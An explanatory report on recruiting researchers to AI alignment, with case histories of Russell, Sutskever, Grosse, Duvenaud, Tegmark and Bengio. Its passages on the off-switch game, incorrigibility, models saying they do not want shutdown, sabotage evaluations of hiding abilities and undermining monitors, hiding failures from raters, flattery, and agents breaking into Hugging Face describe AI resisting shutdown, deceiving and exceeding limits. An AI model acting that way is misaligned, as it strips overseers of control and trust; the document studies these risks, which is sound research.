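| Thought such AI would arrive eventually | 73 | 97 interviewed |
| Accepted the first argument at some point | 55 | 97 interviewed |
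| Accepted the second argument at some point | 55 | 97 interviewed |
| Might work on alignment, with reservations | 13 | 55 who answered the question |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 | 82 who answered the follow-up |
| Reported a new action at work | 12 | 82 who answered the follow-up |

Three more interviewees already worked on alignment. The count for agreement is generous because it includes anyone who ever called an argument valid. At least 18 people called the first argument valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another. The share who might work on alignment, 13 of 55, is also inflated, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, and most of them would presumably have said no.

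### From agreement to changed work

Among the people Gates asked, accepting the first argument made little visible difference to interest in working on alignment. Of the 37 who accepted it and gave a clear answer about working on alignment, nine were interested. Of the 13 who did not accept it and gave a clear answer, four were. The individual answers therefore do not fit a reading of the table as a funnel, in which agreement leads to interest and interest leads to action.

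Eleven of the 13 interested researchers answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new at work. All 12 people who did report a new action had either said no to alignment research or not given a usable answer. With numbers this small, the result could easily be chance. If the 12 people who acted had been spread at random among the 82 respondents, there would have been about a 15% chance that none were in the interested group. The result is still some evidence against counting expressions of interest as recruits.

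Reports of a lasting effect on beliefs are also hard to interpret. Only 45% of those who had accepted the first argument reported one, compared with 60% of everyone else. Some of those who accepted it had probably thought about the subject before, while some of the others may have found the conversation memorable without being persuaded. Those who accepted the argument were more likely to report a new action (19% compared with 9%), but these percentages represent only nine and three people.

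Even those 12 actions are probably an upper limit on how many researchers changed their work because of the interviews. The researchers answered yes or no, so an action could have been anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. They gave their answers to the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said yes to be polite. There was also no control group, and some researchers would surely have done something new about AI safety in those months without an interview.

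The effort was modest, at five to eight hours of conversation per reported action, plus the work of finding and paying people. People disagree about whether it could be repeated on a large scale. In an online debate about recruiting AI researchers this way, a sceptic objected that there were far too many to talk to one by one, and that several prominent researchers had probably spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. A supporter replied that fewer than a thousand people drive most of the progress in AI, so outreach could concentrate on them.

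The interviews are also dated. They took place months before ChatGPT's release, when Gates had to use GPT-3 as an example of what AI could do. About a fifth of the interviewees thought AI of the kind described would never arrive, and nobody in that group showed any interest in alignment research. More researchers would probably accept today that such AI will arrive, but the state of the technology in 2022 does less to explain why agreement was only weakly linked to interest, and interest to action.

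*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reported that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation was moderate (0.37 among 67 people), and Gates examined many relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons. Those who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, but h-index showed no clear relation to willingness to work on alignment. If this holds for more senior people, a distinguished researcher is more likely than a junior one to agree that there is a problem, but no more likely to want to work on it.

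Interviewees who were not interested often said that they had other priorities, that they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems, or that they were too far from the forefront of the field to help. Those who were interested mostly wanted to learn more or to have a specific question to work on. Gates came to suspect that many thought they were being asked whether they had room for a project close to their current research, and concluded that recruiters should bring concrete problems that suit each person's skills. Bergemann and Morris found such a problem in sandbagging. But the closer a problem is to someone's existing research, the harder it is for a funder to tell whether that person has changed direction or only relabeled their work.

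## Case histories: Stuart Russell and other AI researchers who redirected their laboratories

Stuart Russell's change of direction began with a fault in his own textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries teach from it, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. The first edition described AI as the design of agents that maximise some measure of performance, such as winning a game. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell said that in 1994 he had missed the weakness of this "standard model": nobody can put everything that matters into one measure. The book already contained an example of the problem, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it collects and can do best by dumping the dirt and collecting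 it again.

Russell had little professional need to change subjects. He has an endowed chair at Berkeley and won the Computers and Thought Award, one of the field's main prizes, according to Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*. He publicly took up AI safety in 2014, when he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about the dangers of advanced AI. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Open Philanthropy had funded him yet.

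### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's alternative is a machine whose only goal is to give people what they want, but which starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from their behaviour. Since the late 1990s he had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's goals from what they do. He therefore brought a familiar tool to safety research, much as Bergemann and Morris later did with mechanism design, but he also reorganised his laboratory around safety.

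*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, presents the idea as a game between a person and a robot. In each state s, the person takes an action a_H and the robot takes an action a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Only the person knows the parameter θ, which represents what the person cares about.

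Suppose a person and a robot are cooking together, and only the person knows the recipe. If she reaches first for an ingredient that only one dish needs, the robot learns more than if she reached for the salt. Because they share a reward, she has a reason to choose the more informative action, and the robot can treat it as a hint. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this teaching because it treats the person only as someone to observe.

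Such games are hard to solve, and in the original method the number of options to search grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor by using the person's knowledge of θ. They also dropped the assumption that she acts perfectly rationally. In the larger games they could then solve, the person did teach, and the robot got more reward when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

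### The off-switch game

The best-known application addresses the problem that Gates raised with interviewees, in which a machine has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Nate Soares and three co-authors at MIRI and Oxford had already tried to adjust a robot's goal so that the robot would accept shutdown. They found that at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

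In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to maximise U, the action's value to the person, but does not know what U is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this uncertainty as a first move by chance, which picks U and reveals it only to the person.

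Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a person who blocks only the bad case gives it +10 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 6. Waiting is therefore better than the next best choice by 4. In general, with a person who judges correctly, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

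Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

Here these are 6 and 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Economists have the same result for the value of information, which is that a free and accurate answer cannot make a decision worse on average.

The result holds only if the person's choice carries information about U. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would yield 1 on average and the robot would do better to act. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the MIRI approach produced indifference at best because it treated the shutdown as an event in the environment, like a lightning strike, rather than as evidence that the robot had misjudged something.

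### When the machine stops deferring

The argument weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. The table uses the same values of +10 and −10 but varies the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
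|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 99% the robot gains almost nothing from consulting a perfect judge and loses by consulting a fallible one. For these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and argue that people would sometimes want it. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. A robot that is confident and right loses nothing by going ahead. They also expect people to make fewer errors when more is at stake and build this into their model, which favours deference in the cases that matter most.

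An overconfident robot can act when it should wait for a person's decision. Suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99% when the true figure is 60%, and knows that the person errs 5% of the time. It expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it acts and gets 2 on average, when waiting would have brought 5.5. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showing that if a programmer makes a mistake in specifying which goals a robot considers possible, the robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command.

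Making the robot very unsure about everything doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would then be nearly useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and extra uncertainty reduced that value by more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that designers must represent uncertainty accurately. This is a fair reply to Carey, but designers who could not write down the right goal must now write down the right range of possible goals, with sensible probabilities.

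The game also ends after one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn by other means, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself. The theorem is best read as showing that a machine's willingness to accept shutdown need not be an extra rule that conflicts with its goal, but it does not show how to build a machine with suitable beliefs.

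### What the Berkeley centre produced

The large founding grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) cannot have produced the centre's central idea, because the paper on cooperative games appeared in June 2016, about two months before CHAI opened. Grants did fund later work. The acknowledgements of the off-switch paper list both Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, so at least one of the 2015 grants led to work that people still discuss.

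By 2022 the centre had branches at Michigan and Cornell, according to CHAI (2022). One of its annual workshops drew more than 200 people. Its reports list papers by Russell, recent graduates and affiliates separately. This is useful because the affiliates would often have done their work anyway, so a total of all the papers would overstate the centre's contribution. CHAI's *Our People* includes Emma Pierson, for example, who studies inequality and healthcare.

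The careers of its students are better evidence of field-building. CHAI (2021) announced the next positions of five people who were leaving. Hadfield-Menell was going to MIT and Karthika Mohan to Oregon State University, both as assistant professors. Two others were joining companies (Google and the self-driving car firm Cruise), and one was starting a master's course. Of the centre's other doctoral students, Rohin Shah went on to lead safety research at DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research. Anca Dragan, one of the professors who worked on the off-switch game, led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind by early 2024. The DeepMind jobs in particular put people from Russell's circle close to the systems he worries about. Some of them would surely have entered the field without the centre, but few places offered a doctorate in the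 subject in 2016.

Much of the centre's early work concerned robots and small simulated worlds, and its relevance to language models is mostly indirect. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This resembles Russell's proposal in that the goal is learned from human behaviour, but the training then uses the learned score as a fixed target, as in the standard model. Russell told ERR Novaator that chatbots flatter their users because companies train them to please, and that a system never fully certain of its goal would avoid this.

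Some of the centre's work addresses that kind of training directly. Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student there, studied how a system should choose which human teacher to ask. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues, including Russell, showed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that if raters see only part of what a system did, training can reward the system for hiding its failures. Other work, such as a paper on learning from recorded data without further trial and error, has little to do with chatbots or loss of control.

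Nobody has yet trained a leading language model to play Russell's assistance game. The most ambitious attempt to scale the approach may be *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant to help people build structures in the computer game Minecraft without telling it the plan. The assistant faced more than 10^400 possible goals, far more than the 2016 methods could handle. However, the designers could still write down the set of possible goals, which is not possible for a general-purpose assistant.

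### Russell as an advocate

The centre's programme included advocacy before ChatGPT existed. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists contributions to the public's and world leaders' awareness of existential risk among the centre's achievements. In 2024, Russell, Tegmark and others put their names to a proposal for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Russell still directed the centre in the autumn of 2026, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, but reporters mostly sought him out for his warnings.

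Russell mainly wants developers to have to meet certain conditions before releasing a system, as aircraft makers must. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development, Russell told NDTV that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, although he thought Amodei's essay also recognised the need for a barrier. He wants chips with built-in locks against dangerous software, and a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model could neither break nor leave out when it copies itself. This off switch would be imposed from outside and would rely much less on the machine's beliefs than the one in his game.

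He has also become more pessimistic about the technical problem. In early October, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributed the view in its title to him. He told an audience in India that current systems would probably not comply with a shutdown, and estimated that human-level AI was one to four years away. Some of his examples are pure speculation. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity*, he imagined machines freezing the Earth by turning off the Sun for a few days. That scenario deserves less weight than his theorem.

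### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever had far more influence than Russell over how companies build AI, but the record of his safety work is much thinner. As a student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea that ever larger models would bring huge gains, and describes how he later came to worry about the consequences.

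Scott Aaronson started working on alignment at OpenAI a year before the company announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team's main published experiment was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and 11 colleagues, including Sutskever. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise systems that know more than they do, so the team put a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

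1. Train a model of about GPT-2's ability on correct answers to a task.
2. Have it label new examples, with the mistakes such a weak model makes.
3. Train GPT-4 on those flawed labels.
4. Compare the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between weak and strong performance the student recovered. If the weak model scored 60% and a properly trained GPT-4 scored 90%, a student that scored 75% would have recovered half. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra term in training rewarded it for favoring its own confident answers over the labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) names two ways a student can overtake its teacher, by correcting errors in the labels and by extending what it has learned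 to cases that the labels cover poorly.

The method did much worse at predicting which of two answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. The experiment may also overstate how well the method would work on a superhuman system. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human text about these tasks, but no text would give a superhuman system the right answers to questions people can't answer, and such a system might be better at copying its supervisors' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model for too long, because it then fits the supervisor's errors. Despite these limits, the experiment gave other researchers a problem they could study cheaply, and they took it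 up. Its paper had 12 authors, so it is hard to say how much of the work was Sutskever's.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, complaining that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal account that the success of ChatGPT had left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for safety.

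A month later Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people. It had about 20 employees when it raised $2 billion in 2025, and it discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion and promised access to its newest hardware (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). By August Safe Superintelligence had more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

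Sutskever's company, SSI, published no research in its first two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The public had to rely on Sutskever's interviews. An investor said that a first model would appear around the end of August, but the company does not seem to have announced one by early October. There were rumours of a model that keeps learning after its release, and Globes found experts unsure whether the company had made AI any safer. SSI may have solved important problems in private, but so far it has produced no technical work in the sense used here. In September, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* still described Sutskever as its chief executive.

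### Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, two professors at the University of Toronto, turned to safety in mid-career with less publicity. They were less famous than Russell, but each had an established laboratory and a well-known result. Grosse and James Martens had published K-FAC, a faster way to train neural networks, in 2015. Duvenaud had helped invent neural ordinary differential equations, which treat a network's layers as a continuous process, and the paper won an award at a leading conference in 2018. Both professors then worked at Anthropic while keeping their posts in Toronto.

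Grosse's first large safety project reused his old method. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Juhan Bae, Cem Anil and colleagues asked which passages in a model's training data had most affected a given answer. Giving a training passage z slightly more weight changes a quantity f, such as the log-probability of the answer, at a rate of

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

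where θ now stands for the model's parameters, L is its error on the passage, and H is a matrix that describes how the total error curves as the parameters change. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, far too many to store. An approximation descended from K-FAC made the calculation possible. When a small model answered that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model they shared its theme, such as survival or machines with feelings. That helps with a real safety question, which is whether such an answer reflects a goal or an imitation of fiction, but it does not settle it.

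Bae and Anil were Grosse's doctoral students, so part of his laboratory moved with him. He seems to have stayed close to Anthropic. Late in 2025 he commented on an internal company document, which evhub (2025) adapted for the public as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could deliberately cause harm. Joe Benton, Misha Wagner and colleagues, including Duvenaud, described four such tests in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024). The tests checked whether a model could steer people towards a bad decision, slip bugs into code, hide an ability during testing, or undermine a system meant to monitor it. The researchers judged that light precautions were enough for Anthropic's models at the time. That judgment is now out of date because models have improved so much, but developers can rerun the tests.

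After returning to Toronto, Duvenaud studied whether people could lose control to AI without any machine rebelling, a question that no test of a single model can answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that they could. It reasons that governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent, and that this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Russell now describes much the same process as the slow way to lose control. The paper has no theorem or experiment, so it falls outside technical work as defined here, and its argument rests on history and economics, in which Duvenaud had no special standing.

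## Case history: Max Tegmark, from cosmology to AI safety

Max Tegmark came to AI from physics, whereas Russell, Grosse and Duvenaud were already computer scientists. He spent his first 25 years in research mainly on cosmology and quantum information, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, and had tenure at the University of Pennsylvania before moving to MIT in 2004. Science Friday's *Max Tegmark* credits him with more than 200 technical papers and with work on a galaxy survey that shared first prize in *Science* magazine's breakthrough of the year for 2003.

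It is not clear that anyone recruited Tegmark. In 2011 he worked on a physics conference with Jaan Tallinn and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, and by 2013 all three wanted to do something about existential risk. That March, Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that later ran workshops with MIRI. In the autumn they met Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student who lived in a Boston group house where people often discussed such risks. The five founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014.

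Krakovna guessed that without this community the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, and the Puerto Rico conference might not have happened. CFAR (2017) published her guess in an account meant to show CFAR's own influence, so it deserves somewhat less weight. According to the same account, some of the founders would most likely have started some kind of project anyway. The community seems to have given them volunteers and confidence more than the idea for the institute.

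The Puerto Rico conference led to Elon Musk's grant money and to the open letter on AI research, which more than 8,000 people had signed by early 2017. Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders at the conference, which eventually led to a job on the company's safety team.

In January 2017 the institute held a private meeting at Asilomar, California, where participants voted on principles for developing AI. It kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Yoshua Bengio signed them, as did Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. Bengio later reorganised his work around safety, while LeCun became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk.

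### Opening the black box

Tegmark changed his research about two years after he founded the institute. In early 2021, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, he recalled that his MIT colleagues had been polite about the change but seemed to think he had lost his mind. He and a few others gradually won over more of the physics department, and the National Science Foundation then gave MIT and its neighbours $20 million over five years for a centre on AI and physics. This was successful field-building for AI in physics rather than for AI safety.

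He justified the change by arguing that most harm from automation has come from people trusting systems they did not understand. One of his examples was the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. He wanted engineers to understand neural networks as well as they understand the motion of rockets.

In an early project called AI Feynman, Tegmark's group took 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, generated a table of inputs and outputs for each, and wrote a program that recovered all 100 formulas from their tables. Searching directly for long formulas is impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The program therefore first trained a neural network to imitate the formula, then used the network to look for simplifying properties that would let it split the problem into smaller ones. AI Feynman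 is a tool for scientists, but Tegmark hoped the same two steps would one day turn an opaque AI system into something people can read.

The group's best-known study of language models is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and Tegmark. They fed place names to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the activations, the long list of numbers h that a network computes internally, at the end of each name. They then fitted a very simple formula,

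(latitude, longitude) = Wh + b,

on some of the names and tested it on others. For places around the world, the formula explained about 90% of the variation in location with the largest model. The same approach recovered dates, such as the years in which historical figures died. More complicated formulas did little better, which suggests that the models store this information in a simple form.

When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole regions, the predictions became much worse, though still better than chance, so the formula had partly learned which names belong together. Reading a map out of a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Tegmark went further in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and by shifting the activations along it they could make the model treat a false statement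 as true. A reliable version of this method might reveal when a system's answers differ from what it represents as true, which is a safety problem.

### How much of it is safety research

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu, Tegmark and colleagues introduced in 2024, are harder to count as safety work. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of n variables, each confined to a fixed range, can be written using only addition and functions of one variable:

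f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 0 to 2n. A conventional network learns a number for each connection and applies the same fixed curve at every node. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns a curve for each connection, and its nodes only add. In a small network a person can plot the curves and sometimes recognise a sine or a square. But these networks trained much more slowly than conventional ones, and the demonstrations were mostly small problems in mathematics and physics.

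Such work is hard to classify as safety research because an understandable network is useful to anyone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the computations inside networks, lists benefits for control and alignment but also the risk of making AI more capable. The Tegmark AI Safety Group says it aims, in increasing order of ambition, to diagnose, improve and guarantee trustworthiness. By that standard, the work on truth counts as safety research, the maps of space and time are a step towards it, and AI Feynman and the new networks are mainly tools for science.

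More recent papers deal with safety directly. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had models play against each other in games such as debate, or hiding and finding flaws in code, and rated them much as chess players are rated. The overseer's chance of winning generally fell as the gap in ability grew, and how fast it fell depended heavily on the game. They also calculated when a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one, would work better than having the weakest system supervise the strongest directly.

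Based on this line of work, Tegmark and the three students proposed that companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. The term refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who estimated the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026), a personal blog, reports that Tegmark's own estimate is above 90%. The games alone cannot produce such a number, because it also depends on how much stronger future systems will be than their overseers and on whether safety would rest only on this kind of supervision.

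### Guaranteed-safe AI

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* profile contains the reasoning behind his most ambitious proposal. He would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove that it was beneficial, because however clever a machine is, it cannot do the impossible. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their plan has roughly four steps:

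1. Let a neural network learn to do a task.
2. Use AI to extract what it learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.
3. Have an AI system search for a proof that the code meets a written specification.
4. Check the proof with a short, simple program that people can inspect.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted hardware that would not run code without a valid proof.

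The following year, Tegmark, Russell, Bengio, Omohundro and others set out a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is correct. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. David Dalrymple, a co-author, set up Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Baez wrote about.

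The main objection concerns the world model and the specification. If the verifier proves that the chance of a violation in the model is at most ε, and the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most δ, the real risk can be as high as ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the proof achieves almost nothing. For an AI system that runs a company or advises a minister, δ could be very large, because nobody has equations for how people will respond. No one can define "cause no serious harm" precisely enough for a proof either, which is the difficulty Russell found in his own textbook.

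Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction is not enough even where a model exists. Errors can enter through the system's sensors, memory, evaluation of plans or execution of actions, and later updates can preserve them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting, and where possible it should be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres a second and can stop within half a second. Its designers needn't predict where people will walk. If they assume that anyone may run towards it at up to 3 metres a second, the gap can shrink by at most 2.5 metres while the robot brakes. If it starts braking whenever someone comes that close, it will stop before they touch, provided its sensors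 and brakes work.

This answers the objection for the warehouse but not for the company or the minister. If the designers of a general assistant allow for everything people might do, hardly any useful action will pass. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems learn models that engineers can also analyse formally, and cites earlier work on measuring the error in such models. Measuring δ would help a great deal, but a measurement made in familiar conditions may not hold once a powerful system starts changing those conditions.

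The approach is most plausible for software, where a specification can be exact. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, is part of this more modest work. The reply to the critics fits Tegmark's politics better than the subtitle of the 2023 paper, which called provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). If guarantees are feasible only for specialised machines, that is a reason to build specialised machines. His group has studied how to do so. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), listed in ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, he and two co-authors found that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broad training.

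### Letters and grades

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Bengio and Musk signed it. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

The letter drew criticism from opposite directions. It cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell objected that the letter put speculative fears ahead of the harm AI was already doing. Tegmark told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention, and that citing someone for one sentence doesn't imply that they endorse the letter. His reply addresses the citation but not really the complaint about priorities.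 Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short and declined to sign.

The institute's next major letter, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities as signatories on the first day, when the total passed 15,000, according to the Future of Life Institute. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the institute has since recorded 134,015. Most of the growth came from the general public, so the total measures the campaign's reach better than it measures expert opinion.

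The statement also exposed a disagreement within AI safety. Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l'AI* describes a split between people who want to make general AI safe and those, like Tegmark, who would rather nobody built it.

The institute also puts pressure on companies more gradually through its AI Safety Index, which it started in 2024. A panel of outside experts grades the leading companies on their safety practices. In July 2026, according to gcoleman86, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel also found that companies had quietly dropped promises to pause near dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic had also led with a C+ a year earlier, so the top grade had not improved, although the panel may have become stricter as the systems became more dangerous.

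In 2026 the institute has tried to build a mass movement. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March, has the support of trade unions, church leaders and politicians from left and right, and had more than a million signatures by September. At a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April, Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

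### What a physicist added

Tegmark's standing helped most in bringing people together. The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, a colleague in his department, spoke at the institute's opening event, and he and Tegmark wrote the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and Russell. Money and organisation came largely from others, including Musk, Tallinn and Krakovna's volunteers. The cosmologist Daniel Holz told the American Institute of Physics that people in his field are predisposed to see the big picture because they know the size and age of the universe. That may explain why several cosmologists took up existential risk, but it isn't evidence that they judge AI better than other people.

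Tegmark's reputation in physics counted for less in machine learning, so his group had to build a new one through its papers. As a tenured professor at MIT, he had the time and the students to do this. Gurnee went on to study the internal workings of language models at Anthropic, and Engels joined Google DeepMind. Kantamneni was admitted to Berkeley's doctoral programme after his master's degree, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025).

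These students have also produced evidence against Tegmark's larger hopes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues tested a popular method for splitting a network's activations into readable parts. Using those parts to detect particular properties of a text worked no better overall than simpler techniques. Engels later helped write DeepMind's case for giving up complete reverse-engineering in favour of partial understanding that proves useful. *Position* (2026), a paper on checking companies' safety claims, treats this change as a retreat and names Anthropic as the main exception. If DeepMind is right, the second step of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, turning what a network has learned into code that people can verify, will not be ready for the systems that worry Tegmark most.

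## Case history: Yoshua Bengio's change of course in 2023 and what followed

Yoshua Bengio, one of Tegmark's co-authors on guaranteed-safe AI, spent most of his career making AI more capable and turned to safety only in 2023. He is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. According to his website, he is the most cited living scientist in any field, which would make him the most eminent researcher, by citations, to take up AI safety.

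### Why he changed his mind

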